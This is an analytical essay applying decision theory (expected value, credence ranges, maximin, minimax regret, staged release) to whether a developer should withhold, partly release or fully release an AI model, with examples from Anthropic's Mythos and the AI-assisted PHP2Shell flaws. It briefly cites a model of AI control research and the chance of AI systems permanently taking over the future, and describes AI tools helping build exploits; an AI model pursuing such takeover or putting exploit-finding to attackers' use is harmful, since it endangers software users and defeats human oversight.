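# Choosing AI deployment policies when it is unknown whether the effects will be good or bad

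## The decision problem and the running example

A company that has trained a capable AI model must decide whether to withhold it, give it to some users or give it to everyone. The evidence available at the time often does not show whether wide use would do more good than harm, and waiting for better evidence has drawbacks too. Statisticians and economists have studied choices like this since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly for medical treatments and public programmes. Analysts who plan water supplies for an uncertain climate have developed other tools for a similar problem. Both sets of tools apply to AI deployment, though not always well.

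Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, faced the choice in April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that the company withheld its most capable model to date from general release and gave it to a consortium of technology companies under an initiative called Project Glasswing. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations, according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

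The model was much better at cybersecurity than its predecessors. A tool that finds software flaws helps defenders fix them, but it also helps attackers exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the balance between offensive and defensive AI capabilities uncertain. Two informed people could therefore disagree about whether general release would make the world's software more or less safe, without either being wrong about any known fact.

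### Policies, states and welfare

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) defines the problem using a choice set, a state space and a welfare function. The choice set lists the available policies. A state is one complete way the world might be, which determines what each policy would bring about. The state space lists every state the decision maker considers possible. The welfare function w(c, s) gives the welfare of policy c in state s as a number. The decision maker wants the policy with the highest welfare in the true state, but does not know which state is true.

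The running example is deliberately simple so that the later arithmetic is easy to follow. It has two possible states, one in which the AI system is beneficial and one in which it is harmful. Withholding the system is worth 0 in both states. Full release is worth +60 if the system is beneficial and −100 if it is harmful. Partial release gives the system to a share δ of its possible users, with δ between 0 and 1, and is worth δ times the value of full release in each state.

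| Policy | System is beneficial | System is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold (δ = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Release to a quarter of users (δ = 0.25) | +15 | −25 |
| Release to half of users (δ = 0.5) | +30 | −50 |
| Full release (δ = 1) | +60 | −100 |

No row is at least as good as another in both columns, so we cannot rule out any policy as plainly inferior. The zeros are a convention. If the system is beneficial, withholding it forgoes 60, but the withholding row does not show that loss. Regret, the gap between the payoff of the chosen policy and that of the best policy in a given state, measures it.

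Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, calls a grid like this a state-consequence matrix and illustrates it with roulette, where the acts are bets and the states are the slots where the ball may land. The rules of roulette determine the rows and columns, but for an AI release someone has to invent them, and much can go wrong in doing so. The single column "harmful" covers both a rise in phishing and an attack on a power grid, with the same value of −100 for each. Outcomes that nobody has thought of have no column at all; Manski concedes that decision theory deals only with the unknowns a decision maker can list.

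Manski wants society to specify the welfare function and researchers to specify the states. A developer that decides alone specifies both, and it also earns the revenue from deployment.

The rule that a share δ of deployment produces a share δ of the consequences comes from the same literature. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) lets the policy maker choose a fraction of the population to receive a new policy and makes welfare linear in that fraction. A footnote adds that when the fraction describes how many people receive the policy, this assumption requires that there be no spillovers from one person to another. AI systems violate this condition. A bank that uses a model to repair its software protects customers who never use the model, and one skilled attacker among the first one per cent of users could do most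 of the damage that full release would have done. Linearity is best treated as a starting point that keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

### What an expected-value maximiser does

Suppose the decision maker can put a probability p on the system being beneficial. The expected welfare of full release is then

60p − 100(1 − p) = 160p − 100,

which is positive when p exceeds 100/160, or 0.625. Above that figure the expected-value maximiser releases fully, and below it the maximiser withholds. In general, with a possible benefit b and a possible harm h, the threshold is h/(b + h). If the harm were only 20, a probability of 0.25 would be enough.

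Releasing to a share δ of users has an expected welfare of δ(160p − 100). Since δ does not change the sign of the bracket, full release is best when p is above 0.625 and withholding is best when p is below it. At p = 0.7, full release is worth +12 and release to half of users +6. At p = 0.6, full release is worth −4, release to half of users −2 and withholding 0. At exactly p = 0.625, every share has an expected welfare of zero, so a partial release can tie with full release and withholding but never beat both.

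*Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (Manski, 2005) shows in general that a planner who maximises expected welfare, with welfare linear in the average outcome, gives everyone the same treatment unless the treatments have equal expected welfare. This surprises people because giving a doubtful system to only some users looks like the natural compromise.

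The result depends on the planner valuing outcomes linearly. Manski imagines a new disease, x-pox, with two treatments, one of which saves everyone who takes it while the other saves no one. Experts agree that the effective treatment is a with probability 0.3 and b with probability 0.7. A planner who values survivors in proportion to their number gives everyone b, and accepts a 30 per cent chance that the whole population dies. A planner who values the logarithm of the survival rate gives b to 70 per cent of the population and a to the rest, because the logarithm falls without limit as the survival rate approaches zero.

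The same change works on the AI example. Say that society starts with a welfare of 200 and the planner maximises the expected logarithm of the total. At p = 0.7 the best share solves

0.7 × 60/(200 + 60δ) = 0.3 × 100/(200 − 100δ),

which gives δ = 0.4. This planner still withholds whenever p is below 0.625, releases to a growing share between 0.625 and 0.8125, and releases fully from there on. The starting figure of 200 is arbitrary, and a larger one narrows the band in which partial release wins. A planner who dislikes large losses therefore has a reason to release partially, but only once the odds already favour release.

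Manski also assumes that the planner decides once and learns nothing afterwards. He notes that without this assumption, there is a separate argument for treating only some people at first, since the planner can use their outcomes to decide what to do next.

### Where the probability comes from

Everything above needed a value for p. Whether anyone can supply one depends on the kind of uncertainty involved.

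Under risk, the probabilities are known. Roulette is the standard case, and x-pox with its agreed odds of 0.3 and 0.7 is another.

Under ambiguity, the decision maker can list the states but has no credible probabilities to put on them. This use of the word goes back to the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg in 1961. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) presents the x-pox example without the odds. Researchers know that one of the two treatments works, but they don't know which and have no time to find out. The table of outcomes is the same as before, but the decision maker can't calculate expected values without credible probabilities.

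Deep uncertainty also covers the model that links actions to outcomes. The DMDU Society, a professional association for decision making under deep uncertainty, uses the term when the parties "do not know, or cannot agree on" that model, the probabilities of its inputs, or which consequences matter and how much. Climate policy is the usual example. Several dozen groups run their own climate models, and Manski reports that comparing the models with the historical record has not identified a best one. A planner choosing an emissions target therefore has to deal with both rival models and unknown quantities within each model.

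These terms overlap. Under the society's definition, missing probabilities are enough for deep uncertainty, and Manski lists "ambiguity" and "deep uncertainty" as related terms from different disciplines. The useful question is whether the parties at least share a model. If they do, they can fill in the table and argue about the probabilities, rather than about what the table should contain.

Taken literally, the running example involves ambiguity at worst, because it stipulates what full release is worth in each state. A real release usually involves more uncertainty. Valuing the release of a model skilled at finding software flaws at +60 or −100 requires estimates of how fast defenders install repairs, how many attackers lack only skill, and how soon a rival will offer the same capability. People who disagree about those things would assign different values in each state. RAND's *Decision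 Making under Deep Uncertainty* also counts disputes over how to value the outcomes as part of deep uncertainty, and the example settles those by stipulation too.

### When the sign is unknown

The quantity at the centre of the dispute has a name. Montiel Olea and colleagues define the welfare contrast as the welfare from adopting a new policy minus the welfare from keeping the status quo:

U(θ) = W(1, θ) − W(0, θ),

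where θ is the state, 1 stands for giving the policy to everyone and 0 for giving it to no one. For an AI system it is the welfare from releasing minus the welfare from withholding. In the running example it equals +60 in one state and −100 in the other. Anyone who knew the state would release if the contrast was positive and withhold if it was negative, and would need to know nothing else.

Uncertainty about the size of the contrast does not always affect the decision. If all the evidence places the contrast between +10 and +60, release beats withholding at every value in the range, so a study that narrowed the range would not change the decision. If the evidence allows anything from −100 to +60, the sign is unknown, and withholding is better at the low end of the range while release is better at the high end. In the formal condition given by Montiel Olea and colleagues, the lowest value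 of the contrast compatible with what the data can reveal is below zero and the highest is above it. More data of the same kind may not help, because two states can generate identical data and still differ in the sign of the contrast.

The size of the effects still matters, because it determines how confident a decision maker should be before releasing. The 0.625 threshold depends only on the ratio of the possible loss (100) to the possible gain (60). But a threshold is useful only to someone who has a probability to compare with it. Suppose a decision maker has a credence range, a set of probabilities instead of a single number, that runs from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected value of full release then runs from −20 to +28, so the expected-value rule doesn't settle whether to release.

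### Staged release, and the steps a developer can take back

Developers rarely treat deployment as a single decision. In a staged release, they widen access in steps and decide at each one whether to continue, hold or withdraw. Partial release is measured by the share δ at a given moment, so a staged release is a sequence of values of δ.

The steps can release larger models, admit more users, or give users fuller access to the model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, recounts how OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected deployers on a hosted service before admitting more. It also describes plans that start with a hosted service and later offer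 downloadable weights, if the developer is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer.

Whether a developer can reverse a deployment step depends largely on how users access the model. With hosted access, users send requests to a model that stays on machines controlled by the developer or its partners. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring use, slowing it down, revoking it, and patching or retiring the model as actions still open to the operator. For example, according to Anthropic's page, the company made Claude Mythos 5 unavailable to its customers, then restored access for a set of US organisations after the US government gave its approval.

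Developers lose this control when they publish a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that once the public can download the weights, no one can roll back all existing copies. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but determined ones will find a copy somewhere else. The developer also cannot make anyone install a fix. Users retrain and merge the models they download and remove their safeguards, and MAIAM points out that a safety evaluation of the original model does not carry over to these modified versions. In the running example, a developer with a hosted system can move δ up or down, but after publication δ can only rise, through other people's actions.

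Hosted access is only partly reversible, for two reasons. Withdrawing a system stops further use but does not undo what users have already done with it, such as repairing a server or stealing a database. The model's weights can also leak. Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days. In economics, how much extra caution an irreversible step deserves depends on what the decision maker could learn by waiting.

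### Three questions for any method

A method for choosing a deployment policy must specify how much to release now, what to watch afterwards, and when to change course. The expected-value rule, as applied above, specifies only the first of these. RAND calls for policies designed from the outset to adjust as information arrives. For a hosted model, a policy that covers all three might admit 10 per cent of users, count confirmed intrusions that involved the model each month, and cut back access if the count passes a figure fixed in advance.

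The answers constrain one another. Suppose that one user in a million would cause a catastrophe. A first stage of 10,000 users then has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, so a first stage without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that the next one is safe. A larger stage would be more informative, but it would expose more people to the harm it was meant to detect. A rule for withdrawing access helps only if the developer can still withdraw it. If an earlier step put the weights online, the developer can do very little when the count passes the agreed figure.

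## Why the sign can stay unknown

A developer that cannot tell whether release would do more good than harm will usually ask for more evidence. Whether it would help depends on why the sign is unknown, and people use "uncertain" for at least four different situations.

Sometimes nobody knows whether a system is harmful, but the decision is easy because the developer knows the odds. If the system in the running example has a known 50 per cent chance of being harmful, full release has an expected value of −20, so a developer who maximises expected value withholds it.

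Often the developer cannot settle on the odds that deployment will do good, because its evidence supports only a range of probabilities, which further argument does not narrow. A pilot may also produce the same data whether deployment would do good or harm, in which case economists say that the data do not identify the effect. And some possible outcomes have not occurred to anyone, so nobody has assigned them a probability.

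A real release probably involves several of these causes at once, but it helps to separate them because their remedies differ. For example, a developer that mistakes an unidentified effect for a small-sample problem will run a larger pilot and learn nothing more about the sign.

### Credence ranges and the sweetening test

Suppose the developer's credence p that the system is beneficial ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, where each value reflects one defensible way of weighing the evidence. The expected value of full release is 160p − 100, so it ranges from −36 to +28.

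The usual starting point for choosing with such a range is maximality, the rule of preferring A to B only if A has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. Full release has a lower expected value than withholding at 0.4 and a higher one at 0.8, so the rule ranks neither above the other. The same is true of partial release. Releasing to half of users has an expected value between −18 and +14, and the threshold for preferring the larger of any two shares is still 0.625. Maximality therefore permits every share from 0 to 1.

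The rule gives no verdict when the range of probabilities contains 0.625, whatever the range's width. A range from 0.4 to 0.6 puts the value of full release between −36 and −4, so the rule favors withholding. A range from 0.62 to 0.95 barely includes 0.625 and puts the value between −0.8 and +52. The rule then does not decide, because one slightly pessimistic probability is enough to prevent a verdict, however favorable the rest are. Critics of maximality find this hard to accept, and it is the rule's least attractive feature.

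A decision rule can leave two options unranked without treating them as equal. If they were equal, a small bonus added to one would settle the choice. A person torn between two very different careers usually stays torn when one employer adds £50 to the salary, so that person did not value the careers equally. In the running example, a developer who is certain that p is exactly 0.625 values full release and withholding equally, so a bonus of 1 for releasing, added in both states, decides the matter. For the developer whose range for p is 0.4 to 0.8, the same bonus puts the value of full release between −35 and +29, and maximality still recommends neither option. The bonus would have to exceed 36 before maximality recommended release.

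New evidence can be too weak in the same way. By Bayes' rule, a test result multiplies the odds that the system is beneficial by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the system is beneficial than if it is harmful. Raising the bottom of the range from 0.4 to above 0.625 requires a ratio above 2.5. Lowering the top from 0.8 to below 0.625 requires a result more than 2.4 times as probable if the system is harmful as if it is beneficial. A well-designed test could provide evidence this strong in either direction.

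The range persists when people cannot agree on what a result means. Suppose users in a pilot find 500 previously unknown flaws in common software. One analyst imagines defenders repairing them, and judges the result three times as probable if the system is beneficial as if it is harmful. Another imagines attackers using the same tool, and judges the result twice as probable if the system is harmful. If both readings are defensible, the new evidence widens the range to 0.25 to 0.92, and the value of full release runs from −60 to +48.

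### What a pilot cannot identify

Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample is. He thinks identification problems are usually the bigger obstacle to good policy, and that researchers understand them less well. His examples come mostly from schools, but they apply fairly easily to AI pilots.

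The most basic problem is that researchers can see each person's outcome only under the treatment that person received. A trial deals with this by comparing groups, but the internet as a whole has no control group. Once a model is in general use, nobody can observe how the same year would have gone without it.

Studies are also short. A preschool programme may affect employment and crime twenty years later, but the study ends while the children are still small. In a three-month AI pilot, researchers can count complaints, refused requests and confirmed misuse, but they cannot learn whether programmers who rely on the model gradually lose the ability to check its work, or what attackers will have learned to do with it by the following year.

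Trial results also depend on who takes part. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with technology companies, which can generally act on a report of a flaw. General release would also reach criminals and small firms that install repairs late or never. For a policy choice, Manski sees no reason to put whether a study's findings hold for the people studied ahead of whether they hold for anyone else. Even a flawless randomised trial among Glasswing members would mainly provide evidence about those members.

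Some effects do not occur in a small pilot. Suppose a pilot includes 1 per cent of the eventual users, who together send five reports of flaws a week to the volunteers who maintain a piece of software, and the volunteers cope. Full release would bring 500 a week. The pilot data would be the same whether the volunteers then found better tools for sorting reports, making the software safer, or were overwhelmed and missed the reports that matter.

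The least familiar item on Manski's list is the mixing problem, which arises when an experiment assigns a treatment but the policy would only offer it. In the Perry Preschool Project, 67 per cent of the children in the programme later graduated from high school, against 49 per cent of the control group. Manski shows that, without further assumptions, the graduation rate under a policy that lets parents choose could be anywhere from 16 to 100 per cent, not just between 49 and 67. The data allow for the possibility that every child would graduate under at least one of the two arrangements, in which case 67 + 49 − 100 = 16 per cent would graduate under either. The rate would then be 100 per cent if every child got an arrangement that led to graduation, and 16 per cent if every child who would graduate under only one arrangement got the other.

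Suppose a trial gives an AI security scanner to some firms and denies it to others, and the shares that go a year without an intrusion match the two graduation figures in the preschool example. Under general release each firm decides for itself whether to use the scanner, so the welfare contrast, measured by the share of firms that avoid intrusion, could lie anywhere from −33 to +51 percentage points. Adding a million firms to the trial would not narrow this range. Nobody expects firms to choose wrongly every time, as the lowest value requires. But they might choose wrongly quite often, for example if the firms most eager to use the scanner have no staff to act on its findings.

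An assumption can settle whether an effect is good or bad. If we assume that preschool never harms a child's chances, the graduation rate is again between 49 and 67 per cent. But Manski warns that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The parties dispute whether a model that is good at breaking into computers makes anyone worse off, so they would not all accept a similar assumption about it.

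### The argument for cluelessness

Manski's planner at least knows which outcome to care about. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Andreas Mogensen, and more recently the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni, have examined the case where a decision maker cares about all of an action's consequences, including those in the far future.

1. The value of an action depends on all its consequences, near and distant, counted impartially.
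2. The indirect and distant consequences probably outweigh the ones we can predict, and there are substantial reasons to expect them to be good and substantial reasons to expect them to be bad.
3. The evidence does not single out one correct way of weighing those reasons, so a credence range describes our position better than a number.
4. For most pairs of serious options, the range is wide enough that each option comes out ahead somewhere in it.
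5. One option is better than another only if it comes out ahead everywhere in the range.

It follows that the total consequences give us no reason to prefer either option.

Malaria nets are the standard illustration of the second premise. Nets save children's lives, which changes the size of the population and in turn affects economic growth, natural resources, wild animals and the pace of technology. Mogensen compares giving to a charity that distributes nets with giving to one that grants wishes to sick children, and argues that maximality permits either. Many readers take this conclusion as a reason to reject the argument, but if the argument holds for malaria nets, it surely also holds for the release of a general-purpose AI model.

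DiGiovanni's main addition supports the fourth premise. Any list of possible outcomes omits some that nobody has thought of, and the listed outcomes are not a fair sample of the missing ones, because people tend to think of possibilities that interest them or that their colleagues discuss. This bias could make the list too optimistic or too pessimistic. The listed outcomes are also coarse, like the single column "harmful" in the running example, and their values depend on unspecified details.

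DiGiovanni illustrates this with research on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control. In one version of his model, the research lowers the chance that AI systems permanently take over the future by 2 percentage points and raises the chance that well-meaning humans shape it by 1 point. He values the AI-controlled future at 0.7 in arbitrary units. The research then has a net value of +0.0058 if the human-shaped future is worth 2.0, but −0.0122 if it is worth 0.2. DiGiovanni describes his inputs as wild guesses, so the figures cannot show that the research is harmful, but they do show that changing one input can reverse the sign.

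A rule that doesn't rank deploying a system against withholding it permits both. A developer that cites deep uncertainty as its reason for withholding therefore needs a further principle that favours withholding.

### Replies and counter-replies

Forecasters object to the third premise, arguing that a range throws away information, and they can point to their record. In December 2017 the website Good Judgment Open asked whether any EU member besides the United Kingdom would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. One participant, who knew little about the politics of the 27 countries, answered 10 per cent. No country scheduled one, so his error score was 0.02, where 0 is perfect and a fifty-fifty guess scores 0.5. Someone whose credence range reached above 0.5 could not even have said that an even-money bet against a referendum was a good one. In the running example,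 a developer that can honestly say 0.7 expects to gain 12 from full release, while a developer with a range from 0.4 to 0.8 has no reason to choose it.

Defenders of ranges answer that forecasters built their track record on questions that resolve within a year or two. Nobody has scored a forecast of how AI will affect the next century, and it is uncertain whether forecasters' skill transfers to such questions. I think the defenders are right about the balance of all effects over decades, but that a developer wastes information if it refuses to put a number on an ordinary forecasting question, such as how many firms will install a repair within a month.

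There are two problems with another reply, that the developer must either release the system or not and so may as well go with its best guess. A forced guess is not necessarily a belief, and turning a range into a single number can be arbitrary. For example, the midpoint between probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 is 0.6, at which full release is worth −4 and the developer should withhold. Expressed as odds, the same range runs from 2/3 to 4. The midpoint is then 7/3, which is a probability of 0.7, at which full release is worth +12. Whether the midpoint favors release therefore depends on how the range is written. DiGiovanni's alternative is to leave the comparison of total consequences open and choose on other grounds, such as a duty not to cause harm. That would give the developer a way to decide, but not a reason to think its choice will turn out better.

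The claim that the unknown effects of releasing a model cancel out is a precise estimate, and it needs as much support as any other. For some choices, canceling out is quite convincing. Releasing a model on Tuesday instead of Wednesday will change the distant future in countless ways, but for every way Tuesday could turn out worse, there is a matching way Wednesday could. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and it gives nobody a reason to worry about the day. The choice between releasing and withholding a model lacks that symmetry. Release puts a new capability into many hands, and there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad results from that, but these reasons don't come in matching pairs.

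The first premise may be the easiest to drop. An agency responsible for network security over the next two years need not weigh the far future, and over that period its credence range may well fall on one side of the threshold. The obvious objection is that the agency gets its answer by ignoring most of what is at stake. People can also disagree about the effects even within two years, as the dispute over AI and software flaws shows.

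### AI that finds software flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. In 2024 one of its developers noticed signs of a memory problem, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team suspected that an attacker could exploit it but found no way to do so. Each possible repair had drawbacks, and work on one repeatedly stalled. On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif separately reported the cause of a flaw that let an outsider run code on a server without a password. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Calif had used AI to develop working attacks.

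The team planned to publish the fixes for this flaw and a related one at an agreed time, but information leaked first. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) relays the foundation's account that Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack and another company shipped the fix early, which let attackers study it. PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that defenders feared attackers would exploit the flaws "at machine speed". Owners took hundreds of sites offline while they installed the fixes.

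Attackers started days before the patches, with the earliest attempts on 17 October, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). They had much less success than people feared. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no sign of mass exploitation by 26 October, although one laboratory had logged more than 50,000 attack requests and a researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers he had made easy to attack. Three days later, Greig reported firmer evidence of real damage in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026). One security firm had counted at least six successful attacks. Another had found 24 compromised firewalls, two of them apparently in a US government-affiliated environment, and traces of AI tools among the attacker's software. In December, Irei was still asking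 in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether October had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

These events support two opposite readings. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's reading, which is that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The other reading is that the flaws had done little harm in more than a decade in PHP, because exploiting them took what researchers at the security firm Wiz called "an exceptionally complex chain of steps", and AI helped work out those steps. OpenAI acknowledged that the same capabilities help attackers build exploits, as Sabin notes.

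The readings differ over how long the flaws would have stayed unexploited without AI, and we can't determine that by counting the attacks in October. The comparison also depends on how many developers are assumed to have withheld such tools. The flaws might have stayed unexploited for another ten years if every developer had done so, but if only one had, attackers could have used a rival's model while defenders had one tool fewer.

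PHP is also unusual because the PHP Foundation could pay several people to work on the repair full time, and at the end around the clock. The foundation doubts that the work would have been possible without that money. Between July and October, its security team also worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. A project run by a few volunteers might have missed the real report among so many. Amateurs can also find flaws, not only professionals like Calif's. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes how he took six hours to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin with two free AI models. More than 40,000 sites use the plugin. He reported the flaw, but someone else with the same models could have kept it secret and used it to attack those sites.

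Finally, the damage is far from fully counted, because attackers can go on probing unpatched machines for years. Greig reports that Cisco's security researchers estimate about half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never be patched, partly because PHP no longer issues fixes for its older versions.

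## Maximin and minimax regret

A developer that cannot put a probability on its system being beneficial must still decide what to do with it. Manski (2024), in *Personalized Patient Care under Uncertainty*, gives the usual advice. The decision maker discards every option for which some other option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, then chooses among the rest. He concedes that there is no optimal way to make that final choice, "only various reasonable ways".

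The first step removes no options in the running example. Maximin and minimax regret are the two best-known ways to choose among the remaining options without using probabilities, and they lead to quite different choices.

### Maximin

In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the statistician Abraham Wald treated a decision under uncertainty like a game against an opponent who picks the worst state for whatever the player does. Maximin is the cautious way to play that game. Given the welfare function w(c, s), it chooses the policy c that solves

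max over c of [ min over s of w(c, s) ].

In the running example, the worst outcome of releasing to a share δ is −100δ, which is least bad at δ = 0, so the maximin choice is to withhold. The size of the benefit does not affect this choice, which would be the same if the benefit were 6,000 or if the harm were only 1.

Maximin favours withholding here because withholding is worth 0 in both states, but it does not always do so. Suppose instead that in the beneficial state, attackers are about to get a similar model from a rival, so that withholding is worth −150 and full release −90. Release is still 60 better than withholding in that state, and the harmful state is unchanged. The worst outcome is now −150 for withholding and −100 for full release, and the maximin policy is to release to about 94 per cent of users, which limits the worst outcome to −93.75. A developer that uses maximin therefore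 has to estimate how bad things could get if it withholds, as well as how much difference release would make.

### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage, another statistician, reviewed Wald's book in 1951. He thought maximin far too pessimistic and suggested judging each policy against the best that anyone could have done in the same state. The regret of policy c in state s is

max over b of w(b, s) − w(c, s),

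where b ranges over all the available policies. Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret over all states is smallest.

If the system is beneficial, the best policy is full release, worth 60, so releasing to a share δ has a regret of 60(1 − δ). If the system is harmful, the best policy is to withhold, and the regret is 100δ.

| Share released | Regret if beneficial | Regret if harmful | Largest regret |
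|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 45 | 25 | 45 |
| 0.375 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

As the share grows, the regret in the beneficial state falls and the regret in the harmful state rises. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

60(1 − δ) = 100δ, so δ = 60/160 = 0.375.

The minimax-regret policy is therefore to release the system to 37.5 per cent of users, which has a largest regret of 37.5. The answer is the same in the version with the rival's model, because every policy's value in the beneficial state falls by 150 and the differences between policies don't change.

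The share of 0.375 equals 1 minus the expected-value maximiser's probability threshold of 0.625, though the share is not itself a probability. At a probability of 0.625, every share has the same expected regret, 37.5.

Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that a policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best policy in every state, and that this is a good property when nobody can say which state is true. However, a partial release is never the best policy in either state, so a developer that releases to 37.5 per cent of users knows in advance that another policy would have been better.

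### Why the share is always a fraction

The calculation works for any number of states. Let α be welfare if everyone gets the status quo, A, and β be welfare if everyone gets the new option, B. If a share δ of people gets B and the rest get A, welfare is α + (β − α)δ.

In states where A is better, the regret is (α − β)δ. If M(A) is the largest value of α − β in any of those states, the largest regret among them is M(A)δ. In states where B is better, the regret is (β − α)(1 − δ), and if M(B) is the largest value of β − α, the largest regret among them is M(B)(1 − δ). M(A) is thus the largest possible loss from the new option and M(B) the largest possible gain. Setting the two regrets equal gives

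δ = M(B) / [M(A) + M(B)],

with a largest regret of M(A)M(B) / [M(A) + M(B)]. In the running example M(B) is 60 and M(A) is 100.

When the sign of the welfare contrast is unknown, both M(A) and M(B) are above zero, so the share lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the system is withheld from everyone, the regret is M(B) if the new option is better and zero if it is worse. Releasing it to a few users lowers the larger figure and raises the smaller one, so the largest regret falls. By the same reasoning, taking the system away from a few users after full release also reduces the largest regret. However large the assumed harm, the share stays above zero, though an assumed loss of 6,000 would reduce it to 1 per cent.

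This formula uses only the lowest and highest contrasts. A developer could add a thousand states with contrasts between −100 and +60, and the share would stay at 0.375. This makes the rule easy to apply, but the answer depends on the two numbers that are usually hardest to estimate.

The value of withholding may also be uncertain, as the PHP case suggested. Suppose it could be anything from −20 to +20, while full release could be worth anything from −100 to +60, with every combination possible. The largest gain from release is then 60 − (−20) = 80 and the largest loss is 20 − (−100) = 120, so the share rises slightly to 0.4 and the largest regret rises from 37.5 to 48.

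A planner who dislikes large losses also releases partially. Suppose again that society starts with a welfare of 200 and the planner values the logarithm of the total. Regret is now a difference between logarithms, and the two regrets are equal when

260/(200 + 60δ) = 200/(200 − 100δ),

which gives a share of about 0.32. Manski shows that the share remains a fraction whenever the planner's valuation rises continuously with average welfare. Maximin withholds either way, since taking logarithms does not change which outcome is worst.

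### X-pox without the odds

A minimax-regret planner facing x-pox, the imaginary disease with one effective treatment and one useless one, gives each treatment to half the population. The largest possible loss from choosing either treatment is the whole population, so M(A) and M(B) are equal, the formula gives one half, and half the people are certain to survive.

A community can spread the risk in this way, but a single patient cannot, because taking both treatments together is fatal. Manski compares the community to an investor who buys both stocks and bonds, but grants that it is also reasonable to argue for giving everyone the same treatment and hoping for the best. The argument for splitting is stronger if people fall ill in two waves. Half of the early patients die, but their deaths show which treatment works, so everyone who falls ill later survives.

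Maximin also splits the population in half in this example. Manski explains that the two rules are equivalent when the best achievable welfare is the same in every state. That condition holds here because a planner who knew the truth about x-pox would save everyone in either state. In the AI example, the best achievable welfare is 60 in one state and 0 in the other, so the rules can disagree.

Splitting gives identical people different treatments, which many people find unfair. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, as with random tax audits and calls for jury service. Medical ethics permits randomised trials when doctors do not know which treatment is better, and this is also when minimax regret recommends a split. Splitting cannot contain the damage when spillovers are large. Manski's example is carbon emissions, which change the climate of the whole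 planet.

### Recomputing the share as evidence arrives

*Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (Manski, 2007) extends the rule to a series of decisions. Under adaptive minimax regret, the planner applies the same formula at each stage, using what they know by then about the largest gain and loss. In the running example, evidence could change the release as follows.

| What the evidence allows | Largest gain | Largest loss | Share released | Largest regret |
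|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 100 | 37.5% | 37.5 |
| Harm limited to 40 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| Harm limited to 15 | 60 | 15 | 80% | 12 |
| Instead, benefit limited to 20 | 20 | 100 | 16.7% | 16.7 |

If testing shows that the harm is at most 40, the developer widens access to 60 per cent of users, and then to 80 per cent if later testing lowers that limit to 15. If testing shows instead that the benefit is at most 20, the developer cuts access to about 17 per cent. Access stays partial until the developer can rule out either any harm, which leads to full release, or any benefit, which leads to complete withdrawal.

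Good results can also lower the share. Manski imagines a deadly disease for which the standard treatment gives patients an average of 3.5 years of life over the next five. A new drug would give them 4.3 years, but nobody knows this yet. At first the average under the new drug could be anything from 0 to 5 years, so the share is (5 − 3.5)/(5 − 0) = 0.30. After a year, 10 per cent of patients on the drug have died, half the rate under the standard treatment. The average must now lie between 0.9 and 4.5 years, so the share is (4.5 − 3.5)/(4.5 − 0.9), or 0.28. It has fallen even though the drug did better than the standard treatment, because the first deaths ruled out the best case, in which every patient lives all five years. The share then rises to 0.35, 0.50 and 0.98, and reaches 1 in the fifth year, when all the outcomes are known.

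Patients in the first group live 3.74 years on average, compared with 3.5 if the planner had waited for proof, but they gain only because the drug happened to be good.

In Manski's other medical example, the new treatment turns out to be the worse choice. It improves the health of patients with a chronic disease of old age, but it costs $5,000, and the improvement over twenty years is worth only $2,900 if a healthy year is valued at $10,000. The planner starts by giving it to 65 per cent of patients. The share drifts down to 59 per cent in year 10, rises to 74 per cent in year 12 after two good years, and drops to zero only in year 18. The loss per patient is small, but for about sixteen years most new patients receive the inferior treatment. If the evidence never showed which treatment was better, the planner would keep splitting patients between them indefinitely.

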